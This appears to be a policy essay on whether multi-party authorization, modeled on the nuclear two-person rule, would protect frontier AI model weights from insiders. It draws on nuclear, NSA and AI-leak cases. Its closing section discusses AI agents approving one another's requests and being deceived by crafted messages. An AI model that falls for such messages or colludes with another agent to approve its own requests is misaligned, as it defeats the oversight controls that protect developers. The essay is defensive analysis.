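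Inattention may be a bigger problem than conspiracy. Sagan argued in a 2004 paper that adding nuclear guards can reduce security, partly because each guard may leave the work to the others. Suppose one approver working alone would catch 80% of bad requests. Two who stayed equally careful would catch 96%. If each relaxed because the other was there and caught only 50%, together they would catch 75%, which is less than one approver would catch alone.

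Something similar happened before Major Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood, a US Army base, in 2009. Two offices of an FBI-managed task force each thought the other was monitoring his emails with a suspected terrorist, and neither was.

Frequent false alarms also wear people down. At the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee, a new detection system produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one. One night in 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters broke in and had time to hammer on the wall of a building full of weapons-grade uranium before anyone checked. An approver who sees hundreds of legitimate requests for every bad one is in a similar position.

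Bunn and Sagan set out to collect failures, so their guide can't show how many thefts a watching colleague prevented. They recommend several layers of protection and think nuclear sites should be able to withstand a small group of insiders working together.

The missile and bomber forces have also had lapses. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Nobody noticed for about 36 hours. The crews thought the missiles carried no warheads, so the case mainly shows that a group can share a false belief. In 2013, the Air Force punished missile officers for leaving a blast door open while a crewmate slept. The following year, it found that dozens of officers at another base had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating. The cheating is more worrying for the two-person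 rule because people who had passed the screening were covering for one another. None of these lapses led to an unauthorized launch, but attempts may be so rare that a weak rule would have had the same record.

The closest precedent for AI companies comes from the National Security Agency. Edward Snowden, a contractor who worked as a system administrator, copied a large number of its secret files and leaked them in 2013. The agency's director then announced a two-person rule for administrators. The leak gave the agency a strong reason to act, but three years later the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had not fully carried out its new controls on privileged access.

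A company could measure its approvers' attention by having its security team slip 100 fake bad requests into the normal flow over a year and count the refusals. If approvers refused 80, the true refusal rate would probably be between about 72% and 88%. The tests would have to be secret. At Y-12, the security contractor told guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings a mock attack would target, and it collected $2.2 million in bonuses for the results. Fake requests would not show whether two approvers would conspire or give in to threats.

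### Would the rule have stopped known AI cases?

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had posted the files publicly. A second approver at Meta could have screened the applications more strictly but could not have watched what the recipients did next. The Mistral leak of January 2024 was similar. The company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer that had received an early model.

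An output rate limit would not have stopped either leak, because both developers had deliberately sent the files out. Keeping the weights encrypted on the recipients' machines would have been more relevant.

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, did involve an insider. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the evidence at his trial. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to his personal cloud account. They covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. While still at Google, he was also founding an AI company in China, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

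In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, a judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stand, and Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

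Ding took documents rather than weights. His uploads averaged about eight pages per working day. At 3,000 characters a page, the plain text would total roughly 6 megabytes, far too little for an output rate limit to catch.

Requiring a colleague's approval every time an engineer opened a design document would be impractical. Requiring it only for sending confidential files to an outside account would be much easier, and might have stopped the theft. The ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. But the 2024 indictment alleged that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while he was in China, so somebody might also have approved his uploads as a favor.

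The alleged bugging at OpenAI is even less like a theft of weights. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on about September 30, 2026. Somebody had plugged it into a USB port about two days earlier. Security cameras had recorded an OpenAI engineer near the room on several dates. In charges that remain unproven, prosecutors accuse the engineer of intercepting or trying to intercept conversations. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026), they also allege that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for the engineer's wife and infant son.

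DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, report that researchers want AI companies to control employees' access to sensitive information more tightly. But the complaint says the engineer was already not authorized to use the room, and multi-party authorization does not stop someone who never asks for permission. A locked door might have helped, as might a ban on being alone in the room if the company had someone to enforce it.

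The two weight leaks came from outside recipients, and the two alleged or proven insiders did not target the weight files. The rule is mainly meant to stop a lone employee from copying weights from the developer's own systems, and none of the four cases fits that description. This is weak evidence that such thefts are rare, because copying a file leaves the original in place and companies have little reason to announce a loss. It would help if companies had to report confirmed thefts, attempted thefts and refused requests to a regulator, which could publish the totals without naming the companies.

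### Are weights enough like warheads?

The nuclear comparison holds better on some points than on others.

| | Nuclear warhead | Frontier model weights |
|---|---|---|
| What a thief does | Removes the original | Makes a copy |
| Normal handling | Rare, planned operations | Constant use by programs and frequent use by staff |
| Access needed | Physical | Physical or remote |
| How long the theft matters | Decades | Perhaps months |
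| Source of the rule | Government orders | Mostly company policy |

Bulk nuclear material is a closer match for weights than a finished warhead is. Bunn and Sagan found that insiders carried out or helped with every known theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are clear. The remaining cases involved bulk material that disappeared without anyone noticing. Someone who skims uranium powder from a factory can leave the records looking normal, much as someone who copies a file can. The United States has urged countries to ship such material in forms that need chemical processing before they can be used in a bomb. Encrypting stored weights similarly makes a stolen copy useless until the thief gets the key.

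Warheads and model weights are handled differently, which counts against requiring two people to be physically present. Warheads spend most of their time in storage or on a missile, so the Air Force can assemble a qualified team for each job. A model in service is always running, and it would be absurd to require two people to be present for every answer to a customer. The requirement is still plausible for rare jobs, such as carrying a full copy of the weights to another data center.

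Remote access weakens the comparison further. A second person in the room can see someone unscrew a panel, but can't see an attacker who has logged in from another country. Multi-party authorization covers remote requests, but an attacker who exploits a flaw to bypass the request also bypasses the approver.

How much protection is justified depends partly on how long a stolen item stays useful. Enriched uranium stolen in the 1990s would still work in a bomb, but a stolen AI model might give the thief only a brief advantage. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Somebody who stole one of those closed models might gain only about three months over somebody who waited and downloaded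 an open one.

But the three-month figure comes from benchmark scores, and the gap could be longer for a particular dangerous ability. A thief could also take a model before its release or train the stolen copy further. Even three months may be valuable if defenders use them to fix the software flaws that a new model can find.

A short lead favors output limits over companions. If a model will be outdated in three months, a limit that makes copying its weights take a year is strict enough, and the company can allow much more data out than RAND's examples do. But a companion must be present for the whole job, however soon the model becomes outdated. To settle how much protection is worthwhile, researchers would need to track how long open models take to match closed ones at specific dangerous tasks.

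The last row of the table may matter most in practice. A missile officer who ignores the two-person rule disobeys an order, but an AI company can rewrite its own policy. In May 2025, Anthropic changed its security standard to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders shortly before putting it into effect. The company may have had good reasons, but it did not need anyone else's permission to make the change.

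Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American schemes for enforcing security rules in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They then rated four approaches for AI developers:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Avoids burdening industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Low |
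| Approval required for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

The government-enforced version would need a new law. Inspectors would visit developers, government teams would try to break into their systems, and a regulator could suspend a company's operations. Under self-regulation, the government could still give developers more access to its staff-vetting programs, which would help a company that wanted nuclear-style screening.

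The ratings are judgments based on case studies and interviews, and don't measure how often people follow a two-person rule. The cheating at Y-12 also happened at a government site, where a contractor's pay could depend on its test results. A legal requirement lets inspectors in, but they still have to find out what people do when no inspection is due. Surprise inspections of companies under both voluntary and compulsory rules would provide better evidence than either side has now.

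### Whom does the rule bind?

The nuclear two-person rule applies to launch crews but not to the US president, who can order a launch alone. In late 1973, Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force pulled him from training and discharged him in 1975. It told a board of inquiry that an officer carrying out a launch order did not need to know whether the order was lawful, and Hering replied that he did, because he was a human being.

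A chief executive could pose the same problem at an AI company by ordering two engineers to send a full copy of the weights to a business partner. The engineers could confirm that the order is real but might not feel able to refuse it. A rule that bound executives would need an approver they could not fire, perhaps a board member or an outside inspector. The usual defense of the President's sole authority is that a nuclear attack may leave only minutes to respond. That defense rarely applies to a company transferring weights, because the company can nearly always wait a day.

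Executives at cloud providers are harder to cover because they don't work for the AI developer. In its standard, Anthropic promises protection from corporate espionage teams but excludes "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. In a public exchange with Anthropic staff, a critic argued that executives at Amazon, Google and Microsoft could order their own staff to extract the weights from machines in their data centers. The critic thought most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's employees, perhaps 50 to 100 of whom had such access. If the term included cloud staff, the exclusion might cover 2,000 to 3,000 people. The critic thought a theft was unlikely, and estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

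One Anthropic employee replied that the company applied the same protections in cloud environments as everywhere else. Another first said that the scenario was outside the standard and doubted that executives would approve such a theft. The second employee later explained that they took "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorized access to the weights. On that reading, the standard protects against cloud staff who can reach the machines but are not authorized to access the weights. The employee had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against such staff, but did not know every detail of how the company had vetted its partners' controls. They also could not explain the policy's wording and said they would push for a clearer version.

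On hardware, a defender of the cloud providers pointed to an Amazon system that gives no Amazon employee any way to read customers' data, and to an outside review that found no gaps in it. The critic answered that people with unlimited physical access to a machine have often found ways to break into it. This concern is reasonable because chip makers' own security claims have not covered physical attacks. Anthropic could resolve much of the dispute by publishing how many people at each partner have authorized access and by paying an independent team to attack a server that holds weights.

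A rule written for employees may also fail to cover AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Companies increasingly give them engineer-level access, including permission to change code and run jobs. If agents made 1,000 requests a day and each took a person five minutes to review, the reviews would take about 83 hours a day, enough work for more than ten full-time employees. Companies will be tempted to let a second agent approve the first one's requests.

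An attacker can't coerce an AI agent by kidnapping its family, but can deceive it with a carefully written message. Two copies of the same model would probably fall for the same message, so they are a poor substitute for two people. A model from another developer might be more independent, but the company would then have to show sensitive requests to a competitor's product. Restricted interfaces and output limits avoid this difficulty because they apply to both people and agents.
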